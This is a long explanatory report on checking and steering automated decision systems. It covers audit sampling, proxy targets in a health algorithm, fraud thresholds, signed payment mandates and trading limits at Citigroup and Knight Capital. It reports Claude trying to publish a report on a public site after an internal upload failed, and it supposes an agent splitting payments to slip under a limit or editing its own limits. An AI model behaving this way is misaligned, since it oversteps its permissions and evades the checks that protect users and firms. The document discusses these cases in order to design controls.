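Here *h* is the error rate that people find in the 500, *m* is the rate the judge finds in the same 500, and *M* is the rate it finds in the other 29,500. λ sets how much the judge's rates count, and is 1 in the original method.

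Suppose people find errors in 10% of the sample, while the judge reports errors in 14% of the sample and 13% of the other transactions. The sample seems to contain slightly more bad decisions than the rest, so the estimate is 10% + (13% − 14%), or 9%. The judge's tendency to overcount errors cancels out because it raises both M and *m*.

If people and the judge disagree on 30 of the 500 disputes, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by choosing the weight λ from the data. Here the best weight is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 9.4% with a margin of 1.8 points. Without the judge, people would need about 1,050 checks to get the same margin.

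The saving in human checks nearly disappears when errors are very rare. Suppose a judge of passed payments recognises 60% of the missed frauds and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good payments. About 94% of its flags would be false, and even the best weight would save only about 3% of the human checks. With the weight λ fixed at 1, the estimate would be much less precise than one from human checks alone. The judge would be more useful for choosing which payments people check. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) propose having people check more of the items the models are least certain about and reweighting the results, much as in stratified sampling.

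So far, researchers have used the method heavily to test AI models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses it to correct the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to rank language models. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest to the processor's use. It monitors a working model with a few true labels and raises an alarm when the model's error rate exceeds the original level by more than a set tolerance.

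A firm still has to plan carefully how many transactions people will check. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that people who treat model judgments as correct overestimate their chance of detecting a change, and so collect too few human verdicts.

### Who checks the checkers?

All of these methods depend on the human verdict being correct. When fraud is rare, even a low error rate among the checkers can badly distort the estimate. If they wrongly call 1% of good payments fraudulent, they report about 30 frauds in a sample of 3,000 that probably contains none. The processor would then estimate about 100,000 missed frauds a day instead of 1,000. It should therefore confirm each suspected fraud, for example by contacting the customer, before counting it. It can use seeded errors to estimate how many frauds the checkers miss.

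Medicare has an independent contractor check the sampled claims. According to CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* (2025), the reviewers include nurses, doctors and certified coders, and patients and providers can appeal their findings. If an appeal succeeds, the agency corrects both the payment and the error rate. Appeals therefore help catch reviewers' mistakes, though providers have more reason to challenge a finding of overpayment than one of underpayment.

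Even then, the result depends on what counts as an error. Medicare counts a payment as improper if the provider does not send records in time. MedPAC found that missing or insufficient documents accounted for 68% of improper payments, some of which may have been justified. A processor should therefore report unresolved cases separately. If it finds six wrong payments in 3,000 and can't settle another 30, it should report an error rate between 0.2% and 1.2%. If the facts are clear but reviewers disagree about the rule, the processor needs to clarify the rule, because a larger sample would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

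Other answers arrive late. Medicare's 2025 rate, for example, covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024. Card disputes arrive sooner, but a processor that counts them by arrival date mixes recent frauds with old ones. It should group them by payment date and compare groups at the same age. Suppose 40% of disputes usually arrive within 30 days of the payment. If a month's payments have produced 12,000 disputes in that time, the processor can expect about 30,000 in total.

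That forecast fails if customers change how quickly they dispute payments. If a new button in the banking app leads 60% of them to dispute within 30 days, the same amount of fraud would produce 18,000 early disputes, and the processor would wrongly forecast 45,000 in total. A random sample gives an earlier figure that does not depend on when customers dispute. Three months later, the processor can compare its checkers' verdicts with the disputes that followed. Neither is fully reliable, since some customers never notice a fraud and others dispute payments they made themselves, so the cases where the two conflict are worth re-examining.

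### What appeals add

An accurate estimate of the error rate does not help a customer whose rent payment the processor wrongly refuses, and a larger sample would not fix this. Medicare's contractors repay the underpayments that the annual sample uncovers, but a doctor underpaid on any of the other billion claims has to find the mistake and challenge it. Medicare initially denied 8% to 14% of claims in 2024, depending on the type, and MedPAC notes that patients and providers can appeal through five levels. The contractors that process the claims also handle the first level, so the later levels matter if a contractor repeats its mistake.

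Appeals also supply information that an audit may lack. The customer knows that the unusual payment was a deposit on a new flat and has a strong reason to explain it. Appeals can also reveal rare faults. If the processor automatically refused all 49,950 good payments that its model flags each day, and 2% of those customers appealed, it would receive about 1,000 error reports a day without looking for them.

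However, the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose the system wrongly refuses customers over 85 twice as often as others, but they are only a tenth as likely to appeal a wrongful refusal. They would file a fifth as many appeals per customer, and the processor might conclude that it treats them unusually well. The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor estimate of the error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

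Appeals are more useful for finding similar errors. If several customers with two surnames report that a name check refused their payments, the processor can search its records for every refusal with the same cause and correct them all, including those of customers who never complained. It can then check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, with extra checks on older customers, to find wrongful refusals that the search missed.

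## Decide what the system should be asked to do

Seeded frauds, audit samples and appeals are all ways to compare a decision with an answer the firm already accepts as correct. At the invented processor, checkers ask whether a refused payment was fraudulent, but not whether the processor should refuse payments that have a 4% chance of fraud, or whether the lowest fraud losses are the right aim. If the aim is wrong, a system can meet it on almost every transaction and people who check the outputs against it will keep reporting no problems, so steering the system includes questioning the aim.

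### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these algorithms. By industry estimates, health organisations apply tools like it to about 200 million people a year.

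The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, costs, age and sex, but not race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for enrolment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider the programme.

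The researchers obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all at one large academic hospital. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. At the score needed for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

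The explanation was that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm predicted the lower spending correctly, but the hospital took lower spending to mean that the patients needed less help.

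### Why checking the scores would not have revealed the fault

A reviewer who compared each score with the patient's bills a year later would have found some predictions too high and others too low, but almost no difference by race. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, they were $5,147 and $4,995. Checking more scores, or checking them more carefully, would only have made the reviewer more confident in the algorithm. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that cost would have passed a conventional test of its validity as a measure.

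The researchers found the fault when they compared the scores with illness instead of cost. Such a comparison does not need a huge sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing between possible targets and reports that the method could identify the least biased one using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

The hospital also had doctors review patients above the 55th percentile. The doctors received extra information from these patients' medical records and could have noticed that some were sicker than their scores implied. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random at each score level, keeping the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that the researchers' test could not distinguish from chance. If it had picked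 the patients with the worst predicted health at each level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other practical matters also affected who enrolled, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgment, but their review corrected very little of the problem.

### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable cost" here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

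| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An insurer that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would reasonably choose the first target. A hospital that wanted to reach the sickest patients would choose the last, which would almost double the share of Black patients in the group. The data can show the effect of each choice, but someone has to decide what the programme is for.

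The study's best-known result is larger. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until patients at the cutoff were equally ill. It shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital should not expect a retrained algorithm to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used health data that a hospital would have only afterwards.

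The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working to put a better target into a future version.

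Later research has questioned whether need is the right target either. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) point out that a patient in a coma may be at very high risk but have little to gain from a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin may gain a lot. They followed 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State who were on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. One group of clinics ranked patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. The other switched to ranking them by how much the care management programme was likely to reduce that risk. The switch was associated with about 92 fewer visits and stays per 1,000 patient-months.

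This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the health system and the company providing the care chose which clinics would switch. Some of the researchers work for that company, and health plans pay it out of the savings from fewer visits. The researchers also still measured success by how much care people used, which can fall because people are healthier or because they have trouble getting to a hospital.

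US law now addresses part of the problem. A federal rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires the health organisations it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A federal court struck out the wider rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the US health department, HHS, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections on race. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues found a fault in an algorithm's target. The algorithm they studied would probably be covered because it used age and sex, but a tool with the same flawed target and none of the listed inputs might not be.

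### Five questions to ask before setting a target

A firm can look for this kind of fault by asking, in order:

1. What outcome does it want?
2. What measure will stand in for that outcome?
3. Which error is worse, and for whom?
4. What does the system have no information about?
5. What result would make the firm change the target or threshold?

One example is the threshold at which the processor refuses an instant payment, where software has to decide alone. A better answer to the first question than "less fraud" is that customers should lose as little as possible to criminals while still being able to pay for things. "Less fraud" is not enough because the processor could achieve it by refusing every payment.

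The usual stand-in for fraud is a customer's dispute, though the two do not always match. Adding more inputs to the model can make it worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show this with arrests, which often stand in for crime. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there make more arrests for the same behaviour. A model that includes neighbourhood predicts future arrests better but may predict future crime worse. Their rule is to leave out an input if, among otherwise similar cases, it is associated with more of the stand-in but less of the real outcome, or the reverse.

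The same could happen with disputes. Suppose customers with the banking app report every fraud and other customers report half. One customer with the app and one without each disputed two payments last year, so the app user probably suffered two frauds and the other customer four. If each customer's frauds next year average one plus half of last year's number, the app user can expect to suffer two frauds and file two disputes. The other can expect to suffer three frauds but file only 1.5 disputes. A model that predicts disputes and has app use as an input will give the app user the higher score, even though that customer is at lower risk of fraud.

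### Which error is worse, and for whom?

The processor's present threshold catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of good payments. The stricter threshold from the staffing example catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%. Suppose a more lenient one would catch 80% and wrongly flag 0.2%. If software refuses every flagged payment and a missed fraud costs $200, the daily results are:

| Threshold | Frauds let through | Good payments refused | Cheapest if each wrongful refusal costs |
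|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 199,800 | less than $0.67 |
| Present | 1,000 | 49,950 | $0.67 to $6.67 |
| Lenient | 2,000 | 19,980 | more than $6.67 |

If a wrongful refusal costs $20, the figure used earlier, the lenient threshold would save the processor about $400,000 a day compared with the present one. A manager who wanted the highest catch rate would choose the strict threshold, which would refuse ten times as many honest customers as the lenient one.

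The $20 covers only the processor's own losses, not the $30 late fee that a customer pays when the processor refuses their rent payment. The $200 also depends on who pays for fraud. If the processor does not refund victims who were tricked into sending money themselves, this kind of fraud costs it almost nothing, and a threshold set to minimise its own costs would let nearly all of that fraud through. That would repeat the hospital's mistake of using an organisation's spending to measure what happens to other people.

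Errors can fall mainly on one group even when the scores are equally reliable for everyone. Suppose half of the 10,000 daily frauds are among one million payments from new accounts, and half are among the other nine million. Suppose also that, at the present threshold, the model catches 90% of the fraud in each group and 15% of the alerts in each group are fraudulent. The processor then refuses 2.5% of good payments from new accounts but only 0.28% of the others, so honest customers with new accounts are refused nine times as often.

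This conflict is mathematical, and a better model would not necessarily remove it. Loftus and colleagues describe the proofs in a review reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. When the true rate of the predicted outcome differs between groups, a score generally can't mean the same thing for both and also produce the same error rates in both, except in special cases such as a score that makes no errors. The processor could use a higher threshold for new accounts, but it would then let more fraud through on them. Someone has to decide how much of the burden newcomers should carry, and examining refusals one at a time will not answer that.

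### What the threshold leaves out, and when to move it

The processor knows the amount of a payment but not what happens if it fails. A refusal may delay the purchase of a video game, or of medicine that costs the same. Answering the fourth question should therefore produce a list of things to find out by other means, such as phoning customers whose payments were refused.

The fifth question is most useful if the processor answers it in advance. If wrongly refusing a $200 payment costs $20, refusing is worthwhile only when the risk of fraud is above about 9%. The processor could commit to raising the threshold if fewer than 9% of the payments just above it turn out to be fraudulent. It has to check the payments near the threshold because the average for all refused payments can be misleading. In the example, 15% of all refused payments are fraudulent, which looks acceptable, but the figure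 is only about 3% for payments that the present threshold refuses and the lenient one would approve.

A written commitment also makes it harder to ignore an unwelcome result. U.S. Bank ended its below-threshold tests after they kept finding suspicious transactions. If it had committed in writing to lower the threshold when more than, say, 10% of the tested transactions were suspicious, its managers would have had to explain why they weren't lowering it.

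### Do people pay more attention to plans?

Users can also steer an AI agent by reviewing its plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

That may be true, but the two rates don't establish it. A plan usually contains more to disagree with than a command. It might propose a design the user dislikes or leave out something they forgot to mention, whereas a typical command just reads a file or runs a test. Suppose 78% of plans and 6% of commands contained something objectionable, and users noticed it half the time in both cases. They would reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands while paying equal attention to both. Users may also reject a plan to ask for changes, without having found a mistake.

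No equivalent of the planted-command test exists for plans. A researcher could plant serious faults in some plans and some commands, then compare how often users catch the faults in each and how often they reject sound plans or commands. Until someone does, the best argument for reviewing plans is that there are fewer of them. If a task has one plan and 50 commands, a user can give the plan several minutes, but giving every command that long would take hours.

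A good plan still does not make every later step safe. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. The user would have had no reason to reject a plan to upload the report to the internal drive.

People can also steer AI systems carelessly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad in practice. A user who is tired of approving commands may set a limit too loose to have any effect.

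### Signed spending mandates for purchasing agents

A *spending mandate* is a more formal way to steer an agent. The customer signs a digital statement of what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and other parties check each purchase against it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for this purpose in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers both purchases the customer approves on the spot and purchases an agent makes while the customer is away.

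Suppose a customer wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The agent drafts an "open" checkout mandate, which describes the tickets and the permitted seller, and an open payment mandate, which might allow up to $200 on a particular card before Friday. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a mandate can also limit the payees, the range of amounts and how often the agent may buy. The customer reads and approves the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software instead of a language model. The mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.

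When the sale opens, the seller sends a signed checkout listing the tickets and the price. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and presents them with the open ones. The seller's software checks that the tickets fit the customer's limits. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment, as does the card network if it takes part. If a check fails, the purchase stops and the agent receives a signed error message. These checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. The agent may not reuse an open mandate unless the first purchase was rejected.

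Mandates have two weaknesses as a way to steer an agent. First, the agent drafts the limits that are supposed to restrain it. If it writes $2,000 instead of $200 and the customer approves without reading, the software will enforce the wrong limit. At least the customer has to read carefully only once per task. Second, the limits are a proxy for what the customer wants, much as cost was a proxy for need. Two seats behind a pillar at $99 each would pass every check if the customer had not thought to mention the view.

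The signed records can show afterwards what the customer authorised, but AP2 leaves others to decide how to use that evidence to settle a dispute. If the customer complains about the seats, the mandate might even count against them.

By late 2026, mandates were still at an early stage. In April, Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving AP2 to the industry body that developed passkeys. FIDO Alliance (2026) described AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related Mastercard system, as starting contributions that its members would review and develop further. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

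Adoption is limited as well, so a processor can't yet assume that an agent's payment will arrive with a mandate it can check. Lumar's *AP2*, a software vendor's guide checked in July 2026, describes AP2 as in early pilots. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a shopping protocol that works with AP2, makes mandates an optional extension that applies only when both the business and the agent's platform support it. AP2 also has competitors, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing its own way to share what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

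### Can steering replace validation?

Some critics of human approval would have people design the tasks, rules and limits at the start instead of approving the results at the end. Jason Bloomberg, an industry analyst, lists this among the common remedies in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026). He thinks such remedies may be necessary but are not sufficient, even together, because firms will always be under pressure to loosen the limits and automate the remaining human work.

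The health-care study is good evidence for steering. Changing the target removed 84% of the measured disparity in the manufacturer's data, while the hospital's doctors, reviewing patients individually, had corrected almost none of it. A few people can affect millions of decisions by changing a target, which is more than any review team could.

But the same study shows why steering needs evidence from outputs. Experts had thought about the target, and much of the industry had chosen to predict cost. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. The researchers found that this target was a mistake by linking tens of thousands of scores to what later happened to the patients.

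Some results also can't be known until a system is in use. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends an audit before launch of what the target measures and for whom. It adds that offering places equally could still lead to unequal enrolment, because patients differ in how easily the programme can reach them, whether they trust it and what language they speak. So a hospital has to keep checking who enrols.

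Mandates, too, still require validation. They replace a person's approval of each purchase with a software check. This saves human effort, but the software can check only conditions that someone has written down, and somebody still has to find out whether customers are getting what they wanted.

A processor that tracks only totals can also miss serious harm to individuals. If it moved to the lenient threshold, wrongful refusals would fall by 60%, to about 600,000 a month. Those refusals might affect 600,000 customers once each, which would be a minor annoyance for most of them, or they might affect 20,000 customers about 30 times each, leaving those people unable to pay for anything reliably. The processor should therefore count refusals per customer as well as per payment, and have a person review the accounts of customers it refuses repeatedly.

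## Set limits that stop transactions without waiting for a person

A reviewer may be able to help a customer with repeated refusals, but the system keeps acting in the meantime. If the system has a serious fault, the damage depends on how fast it works, how much each transaction is worth, how often it is wrong, and how long people take to notice.

### How the loss grows

Suppose a system handles *s* payments a second with an average value of *v*, and a fault makes a share *e* of them wrong. If the firm takes *t* seconds to stop the fault and recovers nothing, it loses

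s × v × e × t

If a firm processes 200 payments a second averaging $50 each, and 1% are wrong, it loses $100 a second. It loses $90,000 if it stops the fault after fifteen minutes and $2.88 million if it takes eight hours. The invented processor averages about 116 payments a second, so it would lose a little over half as much.

At $100 a second, the firm loses $30,000 while a reviewer spends five minutes checking. The daily audit sample of 3,000 payments would easily detect a 1% error rate, but by the end of the day the fault would have cost $8.64 million. To keep the loss small, the firm needs software that can stop payments without waiting for anyone.

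### What each kind of limit prevents

A firm can use six kinds of control, and each has a different gap:

| Control | What it does | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Refuses any transaction that breaks a fixed rule, such as a payment above $10,000 | A single ruinous payment | Many small errors |
| Cap on total value or rate | Stops further transactions once a customer, desk or program reaches a set total | A large error in small pieces, or a program stuck in a loop | Errors at normal volume |
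| Delayed settlement | Holds the money for a time before it leaves | Losses from errors that people find during the delay | Errors that people find later |
| Staged release | Gives new software a small share of transactions first | A faulty update that affects everything at once | Faults that appear only in rare cases or at full volume |
| Automatic halt | Stops a system when a measurement passes a limit | Further losses while people look for the cause | Faults that do not change the measurement |
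| Reversal | Takes back completed transactions | Permanent loss | Money that the recipient has already moved |

In the example, a cap on total value would not stop the errors. If the wrong payments are payments the system sends twice, they raise the total by only 1%, which is well within normal variation. An automatic halt could limit the loss to $6,000 if it acted within a minute, but it would have to detect the errors, for example by comparing each amount sent with the amount requested.

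Staged release would limit the loss from a faulty update. If the new version handled only 1% of payments, eight hours of the same fault would cost $28,800. Delayed settlement could save the whole $2.88 million if the processor held payouts to merchants overnight and found the fault before morning. But merchants would have to wait for their money, and the processor couldn't delay instant payments.

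### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the order-entry software created a basket of 349 share orders totaling $444 billion.

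The trader checked the size of the basket, but a price feed was down and the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The box the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 lines at a time. The list mixed hard blocks with soft ones. A soft block for baskets above $100 million had triggered, but its warning could not show the amount because the price data was missing. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, adds that the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this warning. The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override the soft warnings without reading the whole list.

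A final confirmation screen then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked "OK". Clearer warnings might have helped, but this screen was short and showed the correct total.

The FCA traces the orders through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
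| Hard blocks at entry stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Selling algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Algorithm could continue selling | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The notices give different totals for the blocked orders. The $248 billion covers only the hard blocks at entry. The FCA also gives a figure of $255 billion, which includes the seven orders the trading system refused because of missing data and closed markets. The FCA counts 58 blocked orders, but the Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard-block alerts among the 711. The notices don't explain the difference, though an order that broke two limits could have produced two alerts.

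The algorithm was designed to sell gradually over the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the order it had received. Traders use such algorithms to avoid moving the price, but here the slow pace also capped the rate of loss. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

Two teams could have intervened. The desk that normally watched these orders had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of staff leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling, although their own monitoring system contained the explanation. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after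 the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, when a risk system showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

### Why a limit on the total would have worked

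The hard blocks at entry applied to each share order separately, stopping any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader intended (about $166,000), which was too high to catch an ordinary mistake. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million. Each was below the limit, and no hard block applied to their total.

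Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The erroneous basket was 111 times that limit. The FCA concludes that the same block in London would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. Three days after the incident, Citigroup cut the London limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Eight days after that, it added a $4 billion block on a basket's total value.

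The lower single-stock limit alone would not have been enough, because 349 orders of just under $250 million each add up to about $87 billion. The block on the total would also have missed a smaller error. If the trader had only typed an extra zero, the $580 million basket would have stayed under the $4 billion block and triggered only the soft block at $100 million. A hard block set high enough to allow a firm's largest legitimate trade prevents disasters, but catching smaller mistakes requires tighter limits for each desk or trader.

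Citigroup had reasons to distrust its soft blocks before 2022. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, internal auditors found in August 2020 that nobody checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate. After a smaller incident that November, a trader said the pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Such frequent warnings encourage the careless approval that Eric Brandwine described.

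### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent millions of unintended share orders to the market and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the cause to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

Knight's order router split a customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The old code counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether the old code still worked.

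In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old code. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring anyone to check. When orders for the programme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept sending child orders without counting how many had already gone through.

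Knight had installed the software on a few servers at a time, but the orders that would have exposed the mistake arrived only when the programme started, and by then all the servers were in use. A staged release limits losses only if the new software handles real transactions at each stage and someone compares the results.

The first warnings were 97 emails that Knight's systems sent to a group of employees from around 8:01, about an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

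After the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it sold stocks it did not own. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

Knight did have a $2 million position limit on the account that received the unwanted trades, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The positions reached more than 3,000 times the limit, and if they grew at an even pace, they passed it within a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. They also could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because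 the account held trades from several sources.

Knight's staff made the fault worse when they tried to repair it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began running the old code too. The router stayed connected to the market during the attempted repair. The SEC found that Knight had not given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

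A simple check comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have triggered a halt. It would add up the shares in the child orders for each parent order and stop the router when the total exceeded what the customer wanted. It could do this without detecting the old code or the missing update.

### Do these failures tell us anything about AI?

At Citigroup, a person typed a number in the wrong box, and at Knight, conventional software repeated an instruction. Neither case involved modern AI, but the same limits would also work for AI, because they act on what a system sends out, whatever the cause. A $4 billion block would stop a $444 billion basket whether it came from a trader's mistake, a faulty server or an AI agent that misread its instructions.

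An AI agent creates two further problems. First, it may respond to a refusal by trying another route, such as splitting a $12,000 payment in two when the limit is $10,000. It could do this just to complete its task, without intending to cheat. Adding up linked payments would help, as it does against criminals who split theirs. Second, the agent might change the limits themselves, which the processor must prevent.

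An agent can also make mistakes that look normal. The Citigroup and Knight errors were thousands of times too large, so counting was enough to expose them. If an agent pays 1% of invoices to the wrong supplier, each for a plausible amount, it may never reach a cap on value or rate. Preventing those errors requires checking the content of each payment, which a firm might do with a second model.

### What the rules on pre-trade controls require

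Securities regulators already require trading firms to have automatic limits. Rule 15c3-5, the US rule that Knight broke, dates from November 2010. According to the SEC, it requires a broker with direct access to the market to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would put a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also block erroneous orders that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

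The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, is more specific. Firms that trade by algorithm must block orders outside set price ranges and limit the value and size of each order, as well as the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a pre-set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that firms also need a "kill switch" that immediately cancels unexecuted orders. The FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires exchanges to apply their own price and size limits, which may stop an order that gets past a firm's limits.

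These rules cover securities trading, and a payment processor would have to adapt them. Firms also do not always follow such rules well. Knight's staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm complied. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule. In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found significant variation in how well a sample of trading firms complied.

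Firms often set limits too high to be effective. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists unreasonable thresholds among its inspection findings, along with firms that could not show why they had chosen a limit. It also recommends having substitute data ready in case a source fails. At Citigroup, the previous day's price from another source would have revealed the true size of the basket. If no substitute is available, a system can stop when a price is missing instead of using −1.

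### What a false halt costs

An automatic halt also stops good transactions, so it is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds m/(L + m), the same threshold given earlier for refusing a single instant payment. With a wrongful refusal still costing $20 and an average payment of $50, that threshold is about 29%. In the example where 1% of payments are wrong, a full halt would cost almost $4,000 a second to prevent a loss of $100 a second. The processor would do better to keep processing payments while it looked for a narrower way to stop the fault.

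The processor could halt only the part that is failing. If all the errors come from a new version that handles 2% of payments, half of that version's payments are wrong, and halting it alone is clearly worthwhile. The processor could also hold payments instead of refusing them. If a short delay costs only $0.10 a payment, holding them is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.2%. Instant payments can't be held, so a narrow halt matters even more for them.

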